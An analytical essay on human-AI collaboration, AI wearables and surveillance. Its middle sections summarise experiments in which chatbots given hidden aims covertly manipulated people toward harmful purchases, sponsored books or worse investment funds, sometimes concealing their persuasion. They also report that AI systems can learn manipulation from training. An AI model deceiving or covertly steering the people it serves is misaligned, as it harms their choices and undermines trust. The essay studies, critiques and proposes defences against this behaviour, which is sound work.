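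In a sense this pair did better than the machine alone, since the work might otherwise have ended with the 650th idea. But a timer that sent "keep going" every few hours could perhaps have done as much as the person did. The centaurs lost their role in a similar way, when a program learned to choose between engines.

People still have more to do in everyday research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports estimates that OpenAI published in November. Its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

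Better models may not explain the whole increase, because OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. If they learned to pick tasks that suited the agents, they made the kind of human contribution that was missing with the hotel reviews.

People also helped after handing over the work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without help, but this finding is better evidence than the mathematics examples that a person can improve an AI's work.

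What people contribute may also be changing. OpenAI's staff attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that the company's Codex agent helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* draws a more hopeful lesson from chess, that the place where people add value can shift instead of disappearing. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

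None of this is evidence against the claim that a person with a machine is more capable than the person alone. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found Anthropic improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no controlled experiment to prove it.

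### Do these studies test HI?

The literature on HI does not discuss these studies, but its definition, which puts the person inside the machine's feedback loop, suggests that most of the systems they tested were not HI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. A participant judging hotel reviews, for example, could not steer the AI partway through or feel it respond.

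Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar point, but their purpose is to object to the phrase "human in the loop", which they say makes AI decision systems sound safer than they are. They argue that a decision system, unlike a robot's control loop, has no return path, because the people and records that supplied its information don't routinely receive the outcome. If they are right, most of these experiments had no feedback loop.

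The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that the person or the AI can't do alone, which excludes cases like the paralysed UCLA participant, who could move blocks only with the copilot's help. A robotic arm built to carry out its user's wishes has no meaningful score of its own until somebody gives it a goal.

The reply is right about the experiments, but it doesn't support the cyborg prediction, which remains untested. Centaur chess came closer to a feedback loop, since a player could try a move, see how the engine rated it and try another, but the centaurs' advantage still disappeared as engines improved. Explanations are the closest thing in the AI experiments to Mann's observability. They made no significant difference in the 2024 results. In the 2026 results they were associated with larger gains over the person alone, but this doesn't show that the pair beat the AI.

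A closer loop would also slow the machine to the person's speed. Claude produced 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) while finding the 3-SAT algorithm. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. Waiting for a partner to follow every step would have slowed the search enormously, while reading only summaries would have left the partner in a much looser loop than Mann's cyclist.

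HI can also be defended even if the pair doesn't outperform the machine. In his Ars Electronica text, Mann made the dignity of the individual an important goal of HI and described turning the body into "a sovereign space". People may want to steer their own wheelchairs or write their own letters even if a machine would do it better. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that whether the pair outperforms the person alone can be the right standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI's values differ from people's.

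This defence works best when the person in the loop is also the one harmed by their mistakes. An amateur who ignores a chess engine can lose only their own game, but a doctor who overrides a more accurate system can harm patients. In the worked example, 85 patients in 100 would get the right answer instead of 90, and the doctor's self-determination is a poor justification for the five additional errors. Unless the doctor also served as a safeguard, it would make more sense to let the patient choose whether to involve a doctor.

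### Testing whether a closer loop helps

Researchers could find out whether a closer loop would make the pair better than the machine. They would need a task that a machine can do alone, such as flying a drone through an unfamiliar course, and four arrangements:

- A person flies the drone.
- An autopilot flies it.
- The autopilot proposes each stretch of the route, and the person accepts or changes it.
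- The person and the autopilot steer together, and the person feels the autopilot's corrections through the control stick.

The test would have to use the same autopilot and sensors throughout. The HI reply holds up only if steering together beats both the autopilot alone and the exchange of proposals. If it beats only the unaided person, the test would repeat the familiar finding that people do better with a machine's help. As with the UCLA copilot, replacing the person's signals with irrelevant ones would show how much the person contributes.

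Mann recommends long practice, so the participants should train for perhaps a year, with monthly tests and an end date fixed in advance. The centaurs would have passed this test in 2008, so the researchers should then repeat the experiment with a better autopilot to see whether the person still adds anything.

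## Can the same loop let the machine steer the person?

A control stick that lets a pilot feel what the autopilot is doing can also push the pilot's hand. In a January essay, Rosenberg (2026), the engineer behind the Air Force augmented reality system, warns that wearable AI assistants could similarly steer people's beliefs and choices. He expects companies to put assistants in smart glasses, pendants and earbuds, where they will see and hear what the wearer does and whisper unsolicited advice.

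He contrasts these assistants with tools. A tool amplifies what a person does, as a bicycle amplifies pedalling, and the rider stays in control. An assistant also takes in what a person does, but its output influences what the person does next. He calls such an assistant a prosthetic and warns that "we don't know who is steering": the user, the AI or the company that supplied it.

In terms of control theory, this contrast isn't quite right. A bicycle also influences its rider, because a wobble makes the rider steer, and Mann uses it as his example because of this two-way exchange. But a bicycle has no goal for its rider. It never compares where the rider is heading with where somebody else wants the rider to go. Put this way, Rosenberg's objection applies directly to HI, which requires a loop but specifies little about goals.

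### A thermostat with a person in place of the house

In his chapter on augmented reality, Rosenberg compares an AI assistant with a thermostat. The next table sets out his comparison and adds the matching parts of Mann's diagram, which Rosenberg doesn't discuss.

| Part of the loop | Home heating | AI glasses working for a sponsor | HI diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The temperature someone has set | The sale the sponsor wants | No equivalent |
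| Sensor | Thermometer | Cameras, microphones, eye trackers, heart monitors | Path from person to machine |
| Controller | Thermostat | Generative AI | Machine |
| Actuator | Heater | Display and earbuds | Path from machine to person |
| Controlled system | House | Wearer | Person |

A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the goal and turns the heater on or off. Closed-loop influence uses a similar loop on a person. A machine, such as a wearable assistant, tries to change the person's beliefs or actions, senses the reaction and adjusts its tactics moment by moment.

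Rosenberg imagines a man in a coffeehouse who is thinking of buying a car. While he looks away, his glasses add a realistic virtual couple to the next table. The glasses track his eyes and pupils to detect when he starts listening to their conversation, and the couple then mention how much they like their new car. If he seems interested when they bring up the engine, they talk about performance, and if the sound system bores him, they change the subject. He never speaks to them and may not know that they aren't real.

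The loop in Rosenberg's example has the same two links between person and machine as Mann's diagram, and the machine acts on the person through the link that Mann labels "observability". A house has a separate thermometer and heater, but an assistant's voice is both the wearer's main source of information about the assistant and the assistant's main way of influencing the wearer.

Loops like this can be harmless. The self-tuning ankle exoskeletons also treated the person as the controlled system, but few of the older walkers would object, because they presumably shared the goal of walking faster with less effort.

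The sensor lets the machine fit its argument to each listener. Suppose a dealer can sell a car on price, safety or speed, and each matters to a different third of buyers. A poster with room for one argument suits a third of the people who see it. An assistant could mention all three and then stay with whichever one interested the listener. If it reads reactions correctly 80% of the time, it settles on the right argument for 80% of people. If its readings are no better than chance, it does so for only a third, the same as the poster.

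Beliefs are harder to measure than temperatures. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave some versions of the model a harmful hidden aim, some a benign one and some none. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average.

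Four AI models then predicted each person's final rating from the starting rating and the transcript. The best had a typical error (root mean square) of 20 points, while guessing the average change for everybody would have given an error of about 22. An assistant that has only text is therefore poor at judging what people believe. Glasses that track the eyes and pulse might be better at it, though Rosenberg gives no measurements of how much better. A seller may not need to judge beliefs at all, because it can see what people buy.

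### What happens when a chatbot has a hidden aim?

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers, all based on GPT-4o. Participants considered three hypothetical problems about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional troubles, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options included a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist and a subscription with hidden long-term costs.

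Participants rated the options, talked to their adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The neutral adviser tried to help them. The manipulative adviser had secret instructions to promote one of the harmful options, and a third adviser had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative adviser and 12.8% with the neutral one. The gap was similar for purchases, though the paper reports it as 62.3% against 35.8% in the abstract and 61.4% against 28.3% in the results section. The effect is large either way. The list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched, so a harmful goal was enough by itself to produce the effect.

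Among people who used the manipulative adviser for purchases, 86.8% called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about this directly, so more may have suspected one.

These choices had no real consequences for the people making them. The problems may also have been confusing, since people sometimes moved to harmful options even with the neutral adviser. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made the choice more realistic by asking 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as "sponsored". Some people used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading AI models.

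| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

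Random choice would give about 20%. The detection score is the average share of a person's suspicions that were correct, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

Salvi and colleagues found that replacing a search page with a chatbot didn't significantly change how often people chose sponsored books, but giving the chatbot a sales goal more than doubled the rate. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but the best predictors of success were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. The researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbots used, so these are only associations.

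Neither experiment shows how much of the influence came from a feedback loop. A chatbot can respond to what people write, but it may also persuade them simply by writing well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these two effects. Of its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro while others read fixed cards that favoured one side.

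The conversations changed more minds than the cards on public policy and investments. The results for health supplements were mixed. A model with a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen what people already believed. The chatbot and the cards also used different words, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. A cleaner test would compare a normal chatbot with one that argues without seeing the person's replies.

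These experiments show that a conversational AI with a hidden goal can steer people, which is already a serious problem. None of them used glasses or measured anyone's pupils or pulse, so Rosenberg's further claim, that real-time sensing could produce the most effective manipulation yet, remains a forecast, though a plausible one.

### Do warnings help?

The most obvious protection is to tell people that the machine is steering them. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books, and marked those books "Sponsored". In that group 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% in the unwarned group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard errors suggest that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, which may have affected the comparison.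 But even a 12-point fall would leave almost half of people choosing a sponsored book.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested a different disclosure in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Investors chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Given the amount each person had already decided to invest, one fund would pay out more whatever the market did. A chatbot secretly promoted one of the two funds, chosen at random.

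Some investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. Knowing this made almost no difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of these investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of those who heard nothing about a bank. However, nobody told the informed investors which fund would earn the bonus.

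More specific warnings worked much better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. After the AI's third reply, about half of them started to see warnings. This group could open any reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and the aim it might serve. They moved 3.3 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without warnings.

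These warnings may have worked because they pointed to particular sentences and showed which way each one pushed. A "Sponsored" label on a book doesn't flag a discouraging remark about the book next to it. This explanation is tentative because one experiment measured beliefs and the other measured choices. Smith and colleagues also gave no warnings about an honest adviser. If people would have ignored good advice just as readily, some of the benefit came from general distrust.

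The bigger problem is that the warnings drew on a plan the AI had to make before writing each reply. Smith and colleagues also tried working from the conversation alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. Shen and colleagues had a similar problem with existing manipulation detectors, nearly all of which gave scores unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved.

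### Does HI have an answer?

The HI literature doesn't discuss these experiments, which came long after Mann set out his requirements for wearable computers. Still, those requirements suggest a reply to Rosenberg. The wearer should own, operate and control the device, so that no sponsor can set its goal. The device can also filter out unwanted influence. Mann's glasses, for example, could replace a billboard with a waterfall. The wearer should always be able to see how the machine's behaviour follows from its inputs.

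The point about ownership is the strongest part of this reply. In Rosenberg's coffeehouse example, the sponsor buys access to the man from the company that runs the glasses. If the man ran the software himself, the sponsor would have nobody to buy access from. The glasses would then resemble Mann's rather than the remotely operated device for controlling prisoners that Mann condemned.

Many assistants run on a company's servers. A person can own a pair of smart glasses while the controller runs in a data centre, where the company can change its instructions overnight without changing how the glasses look or feel. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports a related concern from a workshop of 30 experts. Someone overseeing an AI agent may see only its final output, even though the important events happened earlier in another company's service, and that company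 may hold the records.

Running the assistant at home would remove the company's hidden instructions, but not what the model learned in training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that AI systems can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. The systems may imitate manipulative writing, or learn that manipulation brings more clicks, viewing time or approval. An owner can't easily find such a habit in the billions of numbers that make up the model.

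Filtering works well on billboards because they have clear edges, but influence in conversation has no clear boundaries and is hard to find, as the failed classifier shows. A filter also can't restore what the assistant left out. If a chatbot describes a good book in one dull sentence, removing that sentence makes the reader even less likely to choose it.

The requirement for visible cause and effect has a different problem, because people can perceive an influence without recognising it. The book buyers could read every word the chatbot wrote, but only 22.3% of those facing open persuasion reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot tried to hide its persuasion. Most buyers suspected nothing, though those who did notice bias could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

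Such a chatbot is observable by Mann's 2001 standard, since the person can perceive its output at any time. It doesn't meet a standard closer to Kalman's, because its output doesn't reveal its goal. The remark that a novel is "a bit slow" could come from an honest critic or a paid rival, just as a display of a cart's velocity doesn't show where the cart is on its track. A simulated face could make this worse because, as Rosenberg points out, an assistant may learn to read its user's emotions, while its own expressions are fabricated and may be chosen for their effect.

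The warnings of Smith and colleagues are the best evidence for HI here, because the machine's influence fell sharply once people could see its plan. They also show that HI has to ask for more than letting a person see and hear the machine. The person needs access to the plan, which the company may not want to reveal.

### Would Rosenberg's rules work?

In his chapter, Rosenberg suggests banning real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact. The essay's more precise proposal would forbid conversational agents from forming control loops around people to talk them into anything they hadn't explicitly asked for help with. Even with a request, it would allow closed-loop influence only for medical, health and educational uses, case by case and with the user's consent.

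The essay's version is better because it takes the goal into account. Almost any useful conversation is a feedback loop. A tutor who sees a puzzled reply and tries another example goes through all four of Rosenberg's steps, and banning loops regardless of their goal would make the tutor worse at teaching.

The rule could still forbid some valuable help. Suppose an assistant detects that a caller is trying to defraud its wearer. It warns the wearer, who disagrees, and then it explains the danger more clearly. This is closed-loop influence that the wearer never requested, and preventing fraud isn't obviously medical, health-related or educational. One solution is to let people make a standing request for fraud warnings. Such requests would have to be specific and easy to withdraw, or companies would bury a request for "helpful suggestions" in the set-up screen.

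Regulators would also have to distinguish help from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find problems with all of them. A change in someone's beliefs doesn't prove harm, because a good news service changes beliefs too. It would be fairer to compare that change with how the person would have changed without the AI, but nobody can observe that directly.

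In the book experiment, the influence was covert, but the harm is debatable. About the same share of people in every group kept their book instead of taking a dollar. When they learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". An unsuitable e-book would be unlikely to meet that standard, even if many people bought one.

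Banning particular tactics wouldn't solve this either, because a company could avoid them all and still steer its customers. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues such as appeals to fear or guilt in the conversations about public policy. Telling the model to use these cues raised the share of replies with at least one such cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model significantly more persuasive.

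Regulating the goals that companies give their assistants would be more practical. Inspectors could read an assistant's hidden instructions instead of judging each conversation. They would also need to examine what the company rewarded during training, because a system rewarded for keeping people talking may learn to manipulate them without being told to.

Rosenberg suggests either requiring assistants to announce when they speak for a third party or outlawing conversational advertising altogether, which he prefers. The experiments on disclosure support a ban, at least until someone shows that a simple announcement works. A ban should also be fairly easy to enforce, because sponsors' payments leave records. But it might make free assistants harder to fund, and it wouldn't stop a company from promoting its own products. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial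 goals, which would cover that case too.

### Whose goal does the loop serve?

The investment experiment offers the clearest comparison, because one fund was always better. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose it. With a chatbot that promoted the better fund, 87.2% did, and with a chatbot that promoted the worse one, 34.4% did. Both chatbots used the same model and chat window, and both had access to the amount the investor had put in. They differed only in which fund they had hidden instructions to promote.

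The two chatbots do not differ on any of Mann's six signal paths. With both, the investor could read every message, reply to it and ignore the advice. They are also the same under the reciprocity rule, because each chatbot sensed the investor through the same messages and was open to the investor in the same way.

Two-way sensing therefore doesn't determine whose goal the loop serves. Mann's demand that the wearer control the device comes closer to doing so, but his diagram doesn't include the goal, and a person with a Halt button may not know there is a reason to press it. To answer Rosenberg, HI would also need a rule that the person must set the goal the machine pursues when it acts on them, or at least be able to find out what it is.

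## Does watching back correct an imbalance of power?

To find out whose goal a pair of smart glasses serves, a wearer has to learn about the company behind them, which usually knows far more about its customers than they know about it. Mann's political argument for reciprocal sensing starts from this imbalance, unlike his control-theory argument. An institution that watches people while hiding itself can check whether they follow its rules without letting them check whether it follows its own.

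Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003), in *Sousveillance*, trace the worry about an imbalance of power to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and therefore behave as if one always is. They think shops and streets now work much the same way, with cameras behind dark ceiling domes instead of a guard. They propose giving cameras to the people being watched, too. They consider privacy rules, such as limits on how long a shop may keep its recordings, "as much pacifier as solution", because other people still hold the recordings.

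### Cameras that forbid other cameras

Mann's clearest example is the casino, which films its customers closely yet was among the places that objected most when Mann and his students walked in wearing cameras. Jewellery shops also objected strongly, and department stores with many ceiling cameras objected more than those with few. Mann and colleagues conclude that objections grow with the amount of surveillance. But a jeweller also has more to fear from thieves than a bookseller, which would explain both the ceiling cameras and the suspicion of a stranger photographing the display cases.

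Mann (2012) coined the word "McVeillance", the title of his essay, for running surveillance cameras while forbidding people to use their own. He wrote *McVeillance* after, by his account, three McDonald's employees assaulted him because he was wearing his computerised glasses. He also points out that some shops ban cameras but print barcodes on their goods that customers need a camera to read.

Mann treats surveillance and sousveillance as independent quantities, so a person can want more of both. He objects to the conflict of interest that arises when the people who run the cameras also make the rules and keep the recordings, not to surveillance itself. In one of his cases, a security guard in Edinburgh followed a cleaner on closed-circuit television and sexually assaulted her. She said footage that could have proved the assault had gone missing. Mann argues that street cameras may reduce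 petty crime but leave opportunities for wrongdoing by people one level higher in authority, and that appointing overseers for those people moves the opportunities up another level. He leaves measuring this effect to future research.

Equiveillance is Mann's name for a balance between surveillance and sousveillance. His 2016 paper doesn't include a measure of this balance, but the 2012 essay has a rough one, the number of surveillance cameras divided by the number of cameras that customers have. A restaurant with eight ceiling cameras and two customers with cameras scores four. Presumably a score of one would be equiveillance.

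This count leaves out who keeps the recordings and what they can do with them, which a better measure would include. If 40 customers have phones, the same restaurant scores 0.2, which would mean that smartphones gave customers more power than the restaurant years ago. But the restaurant's cameras can run all day and feed a single archive, while most of the phones stay in pockets, and the restaurant can still tell a customer to leave.

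### Five performances with wearable cameras

In 2001, Mann and his students took wearable cameras into a shopping district of a large Canadian city. They called these outings performances and wanted to see how people would react when someone broke the unwritten rule that only the shop may film.

| Performance | What the performers wore | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A projector that showed passers-by their own images on the ground, with a web address | People on the street rarely objected, and many took it for advertising |
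| 2 | The same projector with a hidden camera | People on the street looked for the camera, but objections increased in shopping malls |
| 3 | An additional, obvious camera that flashed and clicked every 19 seconds | Shop staff often objected, unless the wearer seemed unable to stop it |
| 4 | Screens that played hidden-camera recordings back to shop staff | Staff were more tolerant if the wearer seemed to be following a company's orders |
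| 5 | Dark domes like those on shop ceilings, with a glossy brochure | In one version, people entered wearing larger and larger domes until somebody complained |

Staff objected much less when the wearer seemed to have little control over the camera. They objected most when the wearer refused to stop filming. They were calmer when the wearer claimed that an employer required the filming, and usually accepted it when the wearer couldn't take the camera off, for example because screws held it in place. When one performer talked loudly into a headset to an imaginary boss, staff stopped objecting.

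The shops tolerated cameras best when the wearer seemed to be just another employee carrying out a distant company's policy. People on the street also responded better to apparent advertising than to art or satire. These reactions are awkward for Humanistic Intelligence, which requires the wearer to be in control.

The performances did expose some deception. In one recording, an employee said the ceiling domes were temperature sensors, and in another, a record shop's owner called them light fixtures. Some managers pretended to be sales clerks and told performers to ask the manager for permission. But when performers asked who was responsible for the surveillance, staff referred them to head office, and head offices referred them to insurers. The performers were mostly filming people who had not chosen the cameras and whose own employers were probably filming them, so a customer who films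 a clerk isn't necessarily watching anyone more powerful.

Mann and colleagues don't report how many shops objected or how often each excuse worked. The same people designed, carried out and interpreted the performances, all in one city. Their work is good evidence that such reactions occur, but it can't show how common they are. They also admit that if everybody watches everybody, the result may "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure".

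### Is mutual transparency fair to the weaker side?

In *The Transparent Society* (1997), the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin made a broader case for watching back. He wants citizens to know enough about one another and about those in power to hold them all accountable. The security expert Schneier (2008) replied in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that equal disclosure doesn't help if the two sides have unequal power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases, open a record in your name or put you on a watch list, but you gain no comparable power by seeing the officer's card.

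Schneier suggests thinking of power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a citizen has a power of 1 and an officer has a power of 2, and each person's gain is the number of facts they learn raised to their power.

| Arrangement | Citizen's gain | Officer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each learns 2 facts | 2 | 4 |
| Each learns 10 facts | 10 | 100 |
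| The citizen learns 10 facts and the officer learns 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Each learns 10 facts, and the citizen's power rises to 2 | 100 | 100 |

More openness on both sides widens the gap from 2 to 90. Schneier therefore wants openness mainly from the powerful, as in the third row. He supports filming the police and describes a 17-year-old murder suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that the interrogation took place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered the suspect seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

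Brin's answer in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* resembles the fourth row. Citizens can raise their exponent by joining campaign groups, or by setting unions against managers and regulators against large companies. He also asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to deserve scrutiny, since the powerful would probably influence the definition and exploit its exceptions. This is a problem for Schneier's position, although the question is easier to settle for a police officer on duty than for a popular blogger.

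Brin defends mutual watching with the example of a restaurant. Diners rarely eavesdrop on other tables, because the people there would notice and disapprove. If paper screens separated the tables, a snoop could listen through them undetected. The example depends on diners being roughly equal and able to see who is staring at them, so it applies less well to a camera that looks like ordinary glasses and makes a recording its owner can share the next day.

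In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, Brin accepts that a majority could still oppress a minority in a society that has exposed its elites. His remedy is a culture that dislikes nosiness more than anything else. That would help, but the people who most need protection would have to rely on other people's manners.

Even a fully informed public may not change anything. McCluskey's *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* gives the example of campaign contributions that reward politicians for sugar import quotas. This influence continues even when the public knows about it, because each person it harms loses too little to vote differently.

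*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, disputes the assumption that people who can see a computer system can also understand and govern it, and sets out ten limits of transparency. A person could read all the numbers inside an AI model without learning why it gave a certain answer, and even someone who knew why might be unable to change the answer. *Transparent to whom* adds that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. The interrogation recording had such an audience, since a defence lawyer understood it and a prosecutor had to respond. Mann and colleagues call George Holliday's 1991 video of Los Angeles police beating Rodney King the best-known example of sousveillance. Millions of people saw it and it led to a trial, but the first jury convicted none of the officers.

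### Who can see whom through AI glasses?

AI glasses give wearable cameras to people who have never heard of sousveillance. Meta (2026) reports that millions of people use its AI glasses every day. Wearers can take photos and videos, or ask an AI assistant about what is in front of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains that photos and videos stay private unless the wearer shares them, but that contractors sometimes review what wearers share with Meta AI. Meta filters this material to remove identifying information.

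The table uses these accounts to work out what each party can sense and inspect. The HI literature doesn't discuss these particular disputes.

| Party | What it can sense | What it can't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer | Bystanders, saved photos and the AI's answers | Who reviews shared footage, and what a model learns from it |
| Bystander | The glasses and a small recording light | The footage, where it goes and what the AI makes of it |
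| Meta | Whatever the wearer shares or uses with Meta AI | Photos that remain private |
| AI model | The images and sound that reach it | Anything the wearer doesn't send |

The bystander is in the worst position. The wearer has at least bought the glasses and can delete photos and voice interactions, but a bystander may have no account with Meta and wouldn't know which wearer's footage to ask about.

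Mann's six-path diagram also omits bystanders except as part of the wearer's surroundings. The reciprocity rule of 2018 does cover them, since the glasses sense them too, but a recording light barely satisfies it. The light shows that a camera is on, but not whether the picture is going to the wearer's phone or to a company's AI.

In 2001, people on the street rarely objected to a stranger's camera, but they could see their own images on the pavement. Mann and colleagues expected people to object less when they could see both the camera and the picture. Meta's glasses show neither very clearly to bystanders, who seem less tolerant of them. *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (Bell, 2026) reports that online hostility is affecting whether owners wear them at all. CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* quotes a woman who learned that someone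 had secretly filmed her: "I had no say." Mann's term for one ordinary person filming another is "coveillance", or watching from the side, which implies more equality than she had.

### Disputes over lights, faces and reviewers

Meta's main protection for bystanders is the light on the front of the glasses. It blinks briefly for a photo and continuously for a video, and has no off switch. From the second generation onwards, covering the light disables the camera. In July 2026 Meta announced an update that also disables the camera if someone has damaged the light. It also said it was removing advertisements for tampering services and taking legal action against people who sell those services. Sunglass Hut, which sells the glasses, tells customers that the light stays on during a live AI session.

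Critics told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some people don't know what the light means or can't see it well in daylight. The same article cites a Financial Times report that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. Executives had discussed leaving the light off while the glasses did this, although the plans could change. Meta said it doesn't comment on internal prototypes.

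Face recognition would let a wearer identify a stranger by name. After The New York Times reported in February that Meta planned to add it to the glasses, EPIC, a US privacy organisation, asked regulators to investigate. In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which three senators acknowledged possible benefits for blind people but asked how Meta would obtain consent from every bystander whose face the glasses captured. According to Gizmodo, Meta had agreed in an earlier $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to obtain express consent from users before scanning their faces. That agreement leaves open how Meta would obtain consent from passers-by who aren't users.

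WIRED then reported that code for face recognition was already in the app that accompanies the glasses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the code was on 50 million phones and that Meta had said the software "does not exist". Meta removed the code a day after WIRED found it. Code on a phone doesn't prove that anyone used it to identify people. Quintin and Alajaji (2026) recount in *VICTORY* that researchers identified the code, journalists publicised it, and a public outcry followed. This supports Brin's view that people can gain power by pooling their efforts.

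The researchers could examine this code because it was on phones that customers owned. Nobody outside Meta can inspect its servers this way, and the evidence about human reviewers came from workers instead. According to *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026), two Swedish newspapers interviewed employees of Sama, a company in Kenya that labelled data for Meta. The employees described footage of people changing clothes, using the bathroom and having intimate encounters. Some said they could see identifiable faces despite the filtering.

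Owners of the glasses sued Meta in a US federal court in March, alleging that it advertised them as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. On August 31 they added bystanders to the case. The plaintiffs argue that even someone who agrees to a recording hasn't agreed to let strangers overseas inspect it or a company train AI on it. Meta told Hong that it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them.

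MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reports similar claims from other users. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes another owner's allegation that his glasses recorded conversations when he hadn't said the trigger words. If he is right, the glasses were recording their wearer as well as the people around him. The courts may reject these allegations.

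Two US senators opened an inquiry in October. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) quotes them calling the glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" and reports that they asked Meta to reply by November 25. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common position on smart glasses. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU member states also support changes to data protection law that could make it easier to train AI on such recordings. The changes would recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for AI training and remove people's unconditional right to object, so bystanders could lose one of the few controls they have.

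### Is it still watching from below?

A camera can be used to watch from below and from above at the same time. Suppose a wearer asks the AI assistant to describe a traffic stop. The wearer is watching the police from below, but the company behind the assistant receives pictures of the officer, the driver and everybody on the pavement. If a million wearers each send ten pictures a day, the company receives ten million a day, while each wearer has only their own ten. In Schneier's terms, the company also has a much larger exponent, because it can combine the pictures and use them to improve its products.

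Mann's ratio doesn't account for who receives the pictures. If six more customers arrive at the restaurant wearing AI glasses, the restaurant's score falls from four to one, which looks like equiveillance. The score stays at one even if all six pairs send their pictures to the same company. The glasses count as sousveillance because customers wear them, even though the company might learn more from them than any wearer does.

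A wearable camera therefore watches from below only if the wearer, or someone acting for the wearer, can keep the recording and use it against a more powerful party. The super-sensing prototype might not meet this condition. According to the Financial Times report, Meta would not store the raw footage and sound, but the wearer would not have access to them either. The wearer could ask the AI what a detective had said but would have no recording to play in court. The lack of a recording would protect bystanders from leaks, but it would also protect the detective from having the recording used as evidence.

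Mann's ownership requirement would solve part of the problem. If software on the wearer's own hardware translated menus and described streets, the company wouldn't need to receive pictures. Its contractors would have nothing to review, and no central archive would combine the views of millions of wearers. Outside experts could inspect the software, as they did with the phone app. But a model small enough to run on a phone would probably be less capable than one in a data centre.

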